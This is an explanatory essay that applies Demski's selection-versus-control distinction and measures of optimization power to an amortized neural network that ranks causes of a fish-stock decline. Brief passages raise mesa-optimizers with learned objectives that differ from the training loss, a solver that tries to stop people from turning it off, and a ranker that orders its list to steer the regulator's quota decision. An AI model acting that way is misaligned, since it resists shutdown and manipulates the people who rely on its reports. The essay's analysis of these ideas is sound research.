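# Selection and control as ways to classify hypothesis search in neural networks

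## What are selection, control and hypothesis search?

Selection and control are two kinds of optimization, which is any process that pushes events towards some outcomes rather than others. A selection process evaluates candidates and returns one. A control process acts during a single real course of events to steer its outcome. The terms, in this sense, come from Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place.

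Engineers now train neural networks to do hypothesis search, which means generating or comparing candidate explanations of some data and favouring some of them. It isn't obvious whether "selection" or "control" better describes such a network, and the answer bears on what could go wrong with it.

### Two prototypes and a thermostat

Demski gave examples instead of formal definitions. His example of selection was simulated annealing, a way to find good solutions when there are far too many possible solutions to check them all. In *Optimization by simulated annealing* (1983), Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi modelled the method on the slow cooling of solids.

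Say a program has to find a short delivery route through fifty towns. It starts with any route, then repeatedly swaps two towns and computes the new length. It always keeps a shorter route, and it keeps a longer one with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the extra length and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it runs. At a temperature of 10 km, it keeps a swap that adds 10 km about 37% of the time, and at 2 km, less than 1% of the time. Early on, the program often accepts longer routes, which gets it out of mediocre solutions. Later it accepts almost nothing but improvements, and at the end it prints one route.

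The program may have checked a million terrible routes, but this used only computing time, and no van has moved. Checking one route didn't make any other route longer, and every route stayed available.

His prototype of control is a heat-seeking missile. Many homing missiles steer by proportional navigation. Two objects will collide if the direction from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks, so the missile's seeker measures how fast that direction is rotating, and the fins push the missile the same way, in proportion to the rotation. This continues until the missile hits or misses. The missile flies only once, and a bad turn early on leaves fewer good turns for later. The paths it didn't fly are only hypothetical, which makes it hard to measure, in bits, how much optimizing it did.

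Demski suspected, without being sure of the engineering, that guided missiles follow explicit formulae and do not search. Proportional navigation is one such formula. A thermostat is a simple example of control without search. Its sensor and switch turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, which keeps the room near 20 degrees even when doors are open or the night is cold. It does this without listing possible outcomes and scoring each one.

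Selection and control can each occur inside the other. A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but between moves it uses selection to examine many positions that never reach the board. Demski thought this kind of search was the best way known to build a powerful controller. Selection can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a network to control a robot by trying out versions of it in a physics simulation.

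### Why Demski drew the distinction

He was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines when a trained network is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. By this definition, the human who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it reliably keeps water in the bottle without running a search. The paper calls a trained network that meets the definition a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer produced by another optimizer, in this case the training algorithm.

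The definition includes what Demski calls selection, such as annealing, and excludes what he calls control, such as a thermostat. He didn't think that choice was obviously right. Bottle caps are no cause for concern, but a plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without containing any apparent target, and a trained network might resemble a plant. It could push hard towards a bad result without making a plan. Demski expected such a system to be capable of serious harm, though not of deliberately planned betrayal, and he added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident.

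Demski had two further motives. One was the problem of embedded agency, which is how to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on. He thought any account of agency and optimization would be confused if it ignored the distinction between selection and control. The other was irritation at seeing people repeatedly mix the two up, and he judged an algorithm differently depending on which job it was for. The stated aim of LessWrong's topic page of the same name, which he last edited in 2021, is to clarify "optimization process" by splitting it into analogous but distinct concepts. Demski ends the essay still somewhat confused about the subject.

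### From prior to posterior

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of some data. Suppose the annual survey of a fish stock shows a steep fall, with young fish down more than adults, and that exactly one of three possible causes led to the fall. The numbers below are made up.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
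| Warmer water | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Disease | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the survey. The likelihood is the probability of this survey result if the hypothesis were true. Boats take mostly adults, so a shortage of young fish would be unlikely if overfishing were the cause, and the likelihood for overfishing is 0.10. Warm water kills larvae, so its likelihood is 0.40. The likelihoods needn't add up to one, since each assumes a different hypothesis. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives three products that add up to 0.21. Dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Overfishing had the highest prior but has the second-highest posterior.

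The sum in the middle, 0.21, is the evidence, and it causes most of the difficulty in practice. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain that for many models nobody can write the evidence in closed form or compute it in less than exponential time. One of their examples is sorting observations into clusters. A hundred observations can be sorted into three clusters in 3^100 ways, about 5 × 10^47, and each way adds a term to the sum.

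The number of hypotheses about the fish can also grow too large to enumerate. If the agency that runs the survey lists ten possible causes, such as overfishing, warm water, disease, illegal catches and a faulty survey, and each may be present or absent, then a hypothesis is a combination of causes and there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. A computer can check that many, at least if each likelihood takes little computation, which gives an exact answer to compare other methods with. Thirty causes give about a billion combinations, and a hundred give about 10^30. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) discusses this case with N yes-or-no unknowns and adds that knowing the evidence (the total probability of the data) wouldn't make the calculation feasible, because any average over the posterior still sums over the same 2^N terms.

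Ranking hypotheses is a little easier. The evidence is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when one compares two of them, and warm water beats overfishing by 0.12 to 0.05 whatever the total is. But one still has to find the best of 10^30 combinations, and the shortcuts have limits. Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend on which) is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved the same of approximate inference, as *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) recounts. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. These results concern the worst case, and many particular problems are easy.

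Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior, and Blei and colleagues describe two main ways to do it. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk among hypotheses, with rules that make it visit each in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference picks a manageable family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior, which turns inference into an optimization problem. Because it optimizes over distributions, it returns the best available summary of belief about all the hypotheses rather than the best hypothesis.

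### Amortized inference

In their standard form, both methods start from scratch with each new data set. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, called such algorithms memoryless and doubted that human brains work that way. They asked 146 people to guess which officers in a military hierarchy had taken bribes. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the easy question helped predict their answers to the hard one, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation disappeared when the order was changed. The effect is modest, but it fits the idea that people store inferences and reuse them.

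For machines, *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) had already proposed doing computation in advance so that a program could later infer a likely explanation from observations quickly. The modern version trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior directly. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, and *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026) explains why it is used here: training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the data sets that later pass through the network. If training takes a thousand hours and each answer takes a second, the average time after a thousand questions is about an hour per question, and it keeps falling as more questions are answered.

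The agency could train its network as follows. A program draws one of the 1,024 combinations at random from the prior and simulates the survey that it would produce. The network receives the simulated survey and distributes probability over all 1,024 hypotheses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the drawn combination. A probability of 0.57 gives a loss of 0.56, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times.

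*From Mice to Trains* (2026) explains that training on simulated pairs of this kind minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's approximation of it. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. The network therefore does worse on average by guessing confidently than by reporting the posterior as it is.

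The guarantee holds for an ideal network on data like the simulated data. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, warn that accuracy and stability degrade when new data come from a different process than the training data. An amortized network applies what it learned in training instead of redoing the calculation for each new case, as a memoryless method does.

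### The loss and the learned criterion

The objective a network learns can differ from the loss it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors scores the same as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that training uses to select among networks the base objective. They call the objective that a network uses to select among its own outputs, if it searches internally, the mesa-objective.

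The same thing can happen in the fish example. Suppose that gaps in a port's landing records can come from illegal catches or staff cuts, and that the network's input includes staffing figures, but every port in the training simulations was fully staffed. One network might learn to move illegal catches up the list whenever there are gaps, while another might learn to also take staffing into account. Both would have the same training loss. On data from a real port that had just laid off its clerks, they would produce different lists, and the first network would rank illegal catches too high, an error that its training loss had not revealed.

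A trained network's learned ranking criterion is the score by which it actually ranks hypotheses. The term is broader than "mesa-objective" because it applies whether or not the network searches internally. The criterion may be very close to the posterior, and a low loss is evidence that the two are close on data like the training data.

### The report and the regulator

The agency has a hypothesis ranker, a system that orders hypotheses and reports the order. The agency feeds in this year's real survey and gets a list of all 1,024 combinations, from most to least favoured. The report goes to the regulator who sets next year's catch, and she may or may not read it.

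The ranker seems to be doing selection, because it ranks candidate hypotheses by a criterion, and giving one a low score doesn't affect whether any fish lives or dies. Amortization makes this classification less clear. A network that goes from survey to list in a single pass may never evaluate the hypotheses one at a time, just as a thermostat doesn't try out temperatures.

If the regulator never reads the report, it won't affect next year's stock. If she reads that overfishing is at the top of the list of causes and cuts the quota, the stock will be different, and so will the next survey, which the agency may well use to train the next network. She has only one sea in which to try this. The report can therefore affect the future stock, though not the causes of the past decline. The network's computation may be exactly the same whether or not she reads the report.

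This matters much more for some systems people are building than it does for fish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that approximates the posterior over statements in ordinary language, with an amortized component that suggests which hypotheses to consider. The paper argues that the network could predict agents, actions and even the effects of its own answers without choosing those answers to cause any particular outcome.

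## What separates selection from control, and where does a hypothesis ranker fall?

Simulated annealing has several features that a heat-seeking missile lacks. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski considered such features one at a time as possible definitions of selection and found a counterexample to each. Applying them to the fish-stock ranker is still useful because they lead to different classifications, and the differences show which facts about the ranker matter.

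### Perfect feedback

An annealing program can compute the exact length of any route, but a missile's guidance system gets the full result of its turns only when the missile hits or misses, too late to use it. So perhaps selection is optimization with perfect feedback on each candidate.

Demski agreed that this definition works at the extremes. If evaluating a candidate takes almost no computation, a program can check them all and return the best. If it takes infinite computation, the program can't filter anything and has to produce one answer with no guarantee that it's good, which he would call pure control. The definition fails for cases in between. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, estimates how good the current weights are from a small sample of the data, so its feedback is noisy. A chess program can't compute the true value of most moves,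 so it uses rough estimates. Demski still counts both as selection, and a thermostat is still a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

Where the ranker falls depends on what makes a hypothesis good. A program that contains the fish model can score all 1,024 combinations exactly if a good hypothesis is one with a high product of prior and likelihood. But if a good hypothesis is a true one, the program gets no feedback, because nobody saw what happened to the young fish. The network does get the truth from the simulator during training. After training, a network that answers in a single pass may produce its 1,024 probabilities without evaluating any candidate, and it has only one chance to get them right.

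Such a network is close to pure control by this test, which is strange because its report may never be used. Feedback affects how hard it is to find a good answer, but it has little to do with whether the answer controls anything.

### Choices that change later choices

Another possible definition is that a process is selection if its choices don't change the options available later. When a program searches for a delivery route, trying one route doesn't change the length of any other. In chess, by contrast, a careless opening can leave a player with only bad moves.

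Some searches look only at small changes to the current candidate, but Demski didn't think this blurred the line between selection and control, because the other candidates are still available. A search can also have an objective that depends on the choices it makes while searching, but he didn't find that case interesting for his purposes. It matters more for a ranker that has to predict next year's stock while the regulator is reading its reports.

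Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying out. Pulling one doesn't change any of them, so by this definition the player is doing selection. Demski calls it control, because the player wins or loses real money on every pull. Suppose one machine pays a euro half the time and another pays a euro 60% of the time. Over a hundred pulls, the worse machine pays ten euros less on average. The player therefore has to weigh learning about the machines against using the one that looks best so far. If the casino offered a day of free practice followed by one real pull, the practice would be selection, even with the same player and the same machines.

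A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), an Alignment Forum post, listed a bandit algorithm's updates to its estimates among the searches that are probably benign, but admitted to not normally calling such updates "search". The same commenter wondered whether Demski's distinction means much for learned algorithms. A ranker also turns evidence into estimates, so the doubt about the word "search" applies to it too.

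On this test, the ranker's treatment of hypotheses is selection, because computing a score for warm water doesn't change the score for disease. The posterior probabilities depend on one another because they have to add up to one. In the example with three causes, if the agency struck disease from the list, warm water's probability would rise from 0.57 to 0.71. But the scores for warm water and overfishing would stay at 0.12 and 0.05, so their order wouldn't change. Evaluating a bad hypothesis also does no harm beyond using computing time.

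If the regulator acts on the reports, though, each report has consequences, like a pull on a slot machine. A year with the wrong quota means lost income or lost fish. Unlike a losing pull, it also changes the stock that next year's report will describe.

### Offline and online

The bandit problem led Demski to the definition he thought was the best so far, in which selection is offline optimization and control is online optimization. Only the end result matters in offline optimization, so gradient descent can produce useless networks for millions of steps as long as it eventually produces a good one. In online optimization every result matters, so few companies would train a network from scratch on a website's live users. Even starting with a good network is risky, because gradient descent can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. An online algorithm also has to handle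 a world that changes while it runs.

Demski thought this explained some of the mistakes he had seen. Researchers developed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, for online use. They now often use it offline to produce a good agent, without caring how the agent performs during training. He was therefore less surprised that black-box optimization, which uses only each candidate's final score, beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

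Demski's counterexample is natural selection. Each animal has to survive in the conditions of its own time, rather than serving as a test for later generations. Those conditions keep changing, and the process never stops to output a winner. Evolution therefore looks like an online algorithm, yet Demski considers it obviously a selection process. He also felt that the definition missed something, and that selection and control differ in type, much as a map differs from the land.

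The agency's ranker is offline both in how it is trained and in how it produces a single list. Nobody applies the thousands of half-trained versions to a real survey or acts on a half-finished ranking. The yearly series of reports is online if the regulator relies on them, because each report then affects her decisions. If the agency also keeps training the network on every new survey, the training becomes partly online, and a bad update could lead to the loss of a season's catch.

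### Inner workings and outward effect

Demski then noticed that the two terms describe different aspects of a system. Calling something a selection process means that internally it tries options from a set and evaluates them somehow, while calling it a controller describes how well it does its job, whatever is going on inside. One system could therefore be both a selection process and a controller, or neither.

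A program that scores all 1,024 combinations and sorts them performs selection internally. A network might produce the same list without going through the combinations, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which system had made it.

The ranker's outward effect depends on the people around it. Suppose that when the stock falls, overfishing moves to the top of the list and the regulator cuts the quota. The stock recovers, overfishing drops down the list, and the regulator relaxes the quota. This system works like a thermostat, with the ranker as the thermometer. The thermometer's reading affects the room's temperature, but the target and the switch are elsewhere, and the thermostat works best when the reading is accurate. So the agency, the regulator and the ranker together can make up a controller even if the ranker alone isn't one.

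### The chess program as map and territory

A chess program is both a selector and a controller, because it uses a search to choose the moves it plays. It succeeds as a selector if it finds the moves that its own evaluation rates highest, and as a controller if it wins.

A program can succeed as a selector but fail as a controller. Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead and finds a line that wins a pawn, but on the seventh move the opponent traps its queen. No other line scored higher within those six moves, so the program made no mistake as a selector. But it has probably lost the game, and so failed as a controller. To Demski, mixing up selection and control looks like confusing a map with the territory, meaning a representation with the thing it represents. The search can do only as well as the program's model of the game allows, but whether the program played well depends on the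 real game.

The ranker also has a map, which is the fish model and whatever the network has learned from it. We can check its list against the posterior that the model implies, or check its top hypothesis against what really happened to the fish. The network that ranked illegal catches first, when the real cause was a port with too few clerks, would fail the second check. The comparison with chess is limited, because a chess program chooses moves to make the board match its plan, while a ranker is supposed to make its list match what happened at sea. The ranker can therefore fail in the territory by being wrong, without trying to change anything there.

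At the end of the essay, Demski suggests that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Engineers look at a selection process from the outside when they measure generalization error, which is a trained network's error on data it wasn't trained on. Decision theorists look at a controller from the inside when they try to find its beliefs, goals and plans. One might then say that every outside view treats its object as control, because the object has only one chance to do well overall, and that every inside view treats its object as selection. Some objects suit one view better than the other, but analyzing a chess program requires both.

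Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier account of optimization Demski was partly reacting to, has a similar idea. LessWrong's page on *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint is useful when assuming that the process has a target makes its outcome easy to predict. For example, someone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can expect Stockfish to win.

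The distinction may still be measurable. In 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, whether it was observer-relative. The reply was that this is an open research question, but that a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting points and despite obstacles. Someone has to pick the target, but the test is objective after that. The ranker may do very well if the target is an accurate list, but it does badly if the target is a healthy fish stock, since after a disastrous year it would only print a different list.

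However, counting a hypothesis ranker as control whenever it is viewed from the outside seems too broad. Its ranking has a generalization error even if nobody uses it, and having one chance to be right doesn't mean the ranker is steering anything.

It's also doubtful how much either view helps predict a system's behavior. A commenter on Demski's essay who had studied control systems pointed out that, roughly speaking, a robot built on one principle can emulate a robot built on the other. The commenter found the distinction more useful for imagining ways a system might behave than for ruling any out.

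### Rival distinctions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it runs an internal search guided by an objective it represents, so behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is one. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself. A one-pass ranker is like an image classifier that takes surveys instead of pictures and outputs causes instead of labels, so by default it isn't an optimizer. A program that scores every combination and returns the best one is an optimizer, even if it produces the same lists as the ranker.

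Behaviour needs careful interpretation, partly because it's easy to read an objective into it. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioral objective" as the objective a system appears to optimize, and they admit that arguably even a brick has one. A bottle cap's objective may be no more than to behave like a bottle cap. In a footnote, they mention a weak point in their search-based definition of an optimizer. They worry about systems that push in a coherent but unsafe direction, and they assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but say it's unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If it isn't necessary, their definition could miss some of the systems Demski was worried about.

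It also matters whether programmers wrote the search or training produced it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), their companion post, describes the best chess and Go programs of the time as hand-coded tree searches with learned heuristics. By their definition, such a program is an optimizer because programmers explicitly built it as one, so it doesn't show that training can produce a search that nobody wrote.

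Another approach is to ask where the candidates are. John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, imagines someone searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks one by one on a balance scale, discarding any that outweigh the reference and keeping the heaviest of the rest so far. Or they can weigh all the rocks, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, make the same comparisons there, and then fetch the winner from the pile. The algorithm is the same, but the spreadsheet version runs on a map, the recorded weights, instead of on the rocks themselves.

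A map takes work to make and can contain errors, such as an inconsistent scale or swapped labels. But someone can make it before knowing what question it will answer, then reuse it for many questions. Wentworth compares this to a capital investment. Amortized inference similarly does work up front that can be reused across many queries.

Wentworth thinks Demski's distinction is usually best understood as one between searching the territory and searching a map, because possibilities that never happened exist only in a model. Hypothesis search would then belong to the map. The fish stock fell because of one actual combination of causes, and the other 1,023 never happened, so they can't be compared in the world. Searching the territory would mean closing half the coast to trawlers for two years and seeing whether young fish recover there. Demski and Wentworth seem to disagree about evolution.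 Demski calls it selection, while Wentworth stresses that it tries only a small part of the space of possible DNA sequences.

In the comments, one reader objected that a map is itself a physical thing, so the only difference is where the information is. Another thought the difference was a matter of degree. The comments also discussed a missile that uses GPS to reach the right area and then its own sensors to find the target. For a ranker, the most relevant objection was that someone has to decide what goes into the map. A spreadsheet of rocks' weights doesn't help someone find the most beautiful rock. Similarly, if the fish died of an eleventh cause that the agency left off its list, the ranker can't select it.

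Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) instead distinguishes systems that solve an optimization problem internally from systems that optimize their external environment. A linear program solver, which finds the best values for a set of variables under constraints, does only the former. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its next action in a table pushes its environment in a particular direction but runs no optimization algorithm internally. Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, thought that some arguments about AI risk rely on an unexplained step from powerful problem-solving to steering the environment. Demski commented that he was fairly sure Skalse's distinction was a more focused form of his own.

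Some readers replied that a computer is part of the physical world, so a solver always optimizes its environment a little. Skalse had anticipated this objection by distinguishing a computer that solves very large linear programs very fast from one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may even be the better solver.

A reviewer of Demski's essay made a similar distinction but treated internal optimization as a special case of external optimization, because a search reliably pushes the computer's own memory towards certain states. The objection was that a search runs within a model, and if the model is wrong, the search may achieve nothing outside the machine. The disagreement depends on whether the machine counts as part of its own environment. The answer hardly matters for the herring, because a ranker can put its memory in perfect order without moving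 any of them.

On Skalse's account, a program that scores every combination solves a problem. A one-pass network may not, because the training algorithm did that earlier, and it may not act to change the world either. Giving the list to the regulator lets the ranker affect the world, but doesn't by itself mean that the ranker chooses the list because of what she'll do with it.

The most recent proposal uses "selective" in a different sense. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) gives two possible reasons why something is very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. A hacker who breaks into a secure system is predictive, while bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic are selective. Tree search in Connect Four is predictive in Douglas's sense,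 though Demski would call it selection. Both count evolution as selective.

This almost reverses the labels for the two kinds of ranker. A statistician's program that scores all 1,024 combinations is predictive, because Douglas's category includes things crafted by a predicting entity. The trained network is mostly selective, because gradient descent shaped its behaviour. One commenter disputed that gradient descent counts as selection, arguing that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps it could take next.

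Douglas warns that selection tends to produce things that generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations, and that people expect too much of them when they mistake them for predictive ones. The network that wrongly blamed illegal catches is an example.

A commenter asked Douglas's readers whether prediction works internally by selection, since it means considering hypotheses and keeping those that fit best. One answer was that a predictive optimizer needs beliefs about the outside world as one of its parts, and that other parts can be selective. By that standard, a trained ranker might contain the essential part of a predictive optimizer without being one, because it has beliefs about fish but does not use them to reach any outcome.

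### Where the verdicts agree and conflict

The table compares a program that scores every combination with a network that answers in one pass.

| Distinction | Scores all 1,024 | Answers in one pass | Does it matter if the regulator acts on the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect feedback | Selection | Closer to control | No |
| Later choices unchanged | Selection | Selection | Yes, for the series of reports |
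| Offline or online | Selection | Selection | Yes, for the series of reports |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Optimizer | Not an optimizer, unless it searches inside | No |
| Wentworth | Search in a map | Search in a map, if it searches | No |
| Skalse | Solves a problem | Possibly neither sense | Not by itself |
| Douglas | Predictive | Mostly selective | No |

The tests broadly agree that a ranker whose reports nobody reads is doing selection. Only the perfect-feedback test puts it anywhere near control, and Demski's counterexamples give good reasons to reject that test. The program that scores every combination can safely be called "selection" in Demski's sense. Douglas's label differs because it describes where the program's competence came from.

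The two criteria conflict mostly over the one-pass network. Hubinger and colleagues' criterion depends on what steps the network carries out, while the offline test requires only that nothing before the final list counts. People who agree on every fact about the network could therefore still get two answers, because its task is selection but the way it performs that task may not be.

The regulator causes the other conflict. The tests about later choices and online use depend on what happens after the report goes out, so their results for the series of reports can change when she starts reading, even if the computation stays the same. That's a good reason to apply the word "control" to the whole arrangement before applying it to the network.

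Suppose the regulator reads lists from two rankers. Both put overfishing first, one because it has the highest posterior probability and the other because that will make her cut the quota. Their lists and their effects on the sea could be the same this year, and they might even search through the combinations in the same order. Skalse's distinction separates them most directly, because only the second ranker chooses its output for the effect it will have on its environment.

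## How is optimization power measured, and how much does a hypothesis ranker have?

Demski's tests classify systems but don't measure how much optimizing a system does, which is usually measured in bits. A ranker has one figure for its choice among hypotheses and another for its effect on the fish, and the two can differ greatly.

### Counting what is at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from how small a target a process hits. His measure needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to measure how many there are. With a finite list, one can simply count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, including that one, and compare this with the total:

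optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, an outcome in the top quarter scores 2, and each further bit halves the share. This logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare.

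The fish-stock network's first choice out of 1,024 hypotheses gets log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits by the network's own criterion. This isn't impressive, because any ranker gets 10 bits for returning the top of its own list of that length, even if it assigns scores at random.

The posterior is a better standard for ranking the hypotheses. Suppose the network's first choice is the eighth best by the posterior. Eight of the 1,024 hypotheses are then at least as good, and the score is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 8) = 7 bits. Someone drawing hypotheses at random would need 128 draws on average to do as well as the network, and 1,024 to find the best. The best hypothesis would score 10 bits, and the 3-bit difference shows how far the learned criterion differs from the posterior at the top of this year's list.

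If hypotheses are judged only by whether they are true, one combination is right and the other 1,023 are equally wrong. Choosing the right one scores 10 bits, and choosing any other scores 0 because all 1,024 hypotheses are at least as good as a false one.

Counting assumes that, without the network, every hypothesis would be equally likely to come up. Another baseline is a person who hasn't seen the survey and picks each hypothesis with its prior probability. The two baselines give different scores in the earlier example with three causes, where warm water had the highest posterior, followed by overfishing and then disease.

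| Choice | Share at least as good, by count | Bits | Share at least as good, by prior | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer water | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| Overfishing | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Disease | 3/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Overfishing scores less against the prior because it was already the obvious guess. The baseline matters even more if the agency makes its list longer. Suppose it adds an eleventh cause that nobody believes in, such as sea monsters. There are now 2,048 combinations, and the same first choice scores 11 bits by counting instead of 10. Its score against the prior hardly changes, since the new combinations have almost no prior probability. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem, which is a fair complaint about the counting version.

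Yudkowsky meant the score to express how surprising such a good outcome would be without an optimizer, so a high score is evidence of one. Another commenter thought this repeated a mistake people make with p-values, because evidence depends on how much more or less probable the actual result is with an optimizer than without one. If the agency knows that an exact program always scores 10 bits by the posterior, a 7-bit choice rules out that program, even though a random pick would do that well only one time in 128.

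### Measuring the same ranker on the fish

The outcomes can also be next year's fish stock levels instead of hypotheses. Suppose that without a report the stock is equally likely to reach any of four levels, and that the regulator prefers more fish. The highest level then scores 2 bits, the second 1 bit, the third 0.42 bits and the lowest 0.

If nobody reads the report, the ranker should score 0 bits, because the four levels are just as likely with the report as without it. The formula alone doesn't ensure this. The stock will reach the best level by luck one year in four, and the formula then gives 2 bits. Averaging over many years doesn't help, because the average score when nobody intervenes is (2 + 1 + 0.42 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.85 bits.

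*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several measures, defines the power of an action as an average of this kind. A commenter on the paper suggested correcting this by subtracting the average score that the outcomes would get if their actual probabilities were the baseline. For the unread report, this gives 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 bits. For a report that always leads to the best level, it gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because an outcome with probability 1 scores 0 bits when its own probability is the baseline.

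So if the regulator reads the report, cuts the quota and reliably gets the best of the four levels, someone has exerted 2 bits of optimization as measured by her preferences. The same outcome scores 0 bits for a shrimp fisher who wants fewer predators in the water and so ranks it worst of the four. The ranker needn't have any preference about the stock.

The 2 bits also belong to the regulator and the ranker together. Suppose she wouldn't have cut the quota without the report, and the report would have had no effect without her. Removing either one would then lose both bits, so giving each full credit would count 4 bits instead of 2. The formula gives no way to divide them. But if she had already decided to cut the quota, the report contributed nothing.

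Selection is easier to measure because a ranker already provides most of what the measure needs. Its score is an ordering, its list is the space of possibilities, and a random pick from the list is a natural baseline. For the sea, someone has to choose whose preferences to use and work out what would have happened otherwise.

The second task led to a long argument in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One person described a robot that tidies a room. If its owner gives a probability of 2,047 in 2,048 that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. A critic found it strange that a fact about the robot should depend on the owner's beliefs, and asked whether nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything and so was never surprised. The reply was that the comparison is with a room that has no robot. Learning more about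 the robot doesn't change that room, and becoming surer that it would stay untidy raises the robot's score. Someone who doubts the hypothetical comparison can test it by setting up the same mess twice, once with the robot and once without.

I think the reply works for rooms. Another critic objected that finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. That objection is more serious for the fish example, because the agency can't set up the same sea twice. It could run its fish model thousands of times with and without the report, but the score would then be only as accurate as the model.

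### Hard to find or worth having

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He imagined an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better, and thought such an AI was nothing to fear.

The ranker's missing 3 bits have the same problem. Choosing the eighth-best hypothesis instead of the best loses 3 bits whether their posterior probabilities are 0.029 and 0.030, where the choice hardly matters, or 0.001 and 0.90, where it matters a great deal.

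Some readers defended the measure. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as possible, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits add almost no benefit. They attributed this to the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. That's true, but it also means that adding up bits from different problems doesn't measure the total benefit.

The measure also ignores how much time and computation a search takes. A critic pointed out that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if it has enough time. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a particular system, with its own hardware and deadline, so a program that somebody destroys before it finishes scores zero. Another commenter compared two puzzles that a random guess would solve equally often. One needs only subtraction and the other is a logic problem with no known fast general method, yet solving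 either gives the same score in bits.

We therefore can't tell from bits whether a ranker searches. The program that scores all 1,024 combinations and the network that answers in one pass get the same score for the same list. Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty with the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which had to work out each game separately. An amortized network likewise gets its ability from one long training run, but the measure counts another 10 bits for every survey.

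*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to measure how much better an outcome is. A utility function gives each outcome a number, but only the ratios of differences between these numbers are meaningful. A good measure should therefore stay the same if we double every number or add ten to each.

One candidate measure is based on the utility expected by default, counted from the worst outcome, and the share of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose the four stock levels are worth 100, 80, 60 and 20 to the regulator. Counted from the worst, they are worth 80, 60, 40 and 0, which add up to 180. The best level supplies 80 of the 180, so reaching it scores log₂ (180 ÷ 80) = 1.17 bits. Doubling all the values doesn't change the score. But adding a fifth outcome that never happens and is worth −10,000 raises it to almost 2 bits, even though the stock itself is unchanged.

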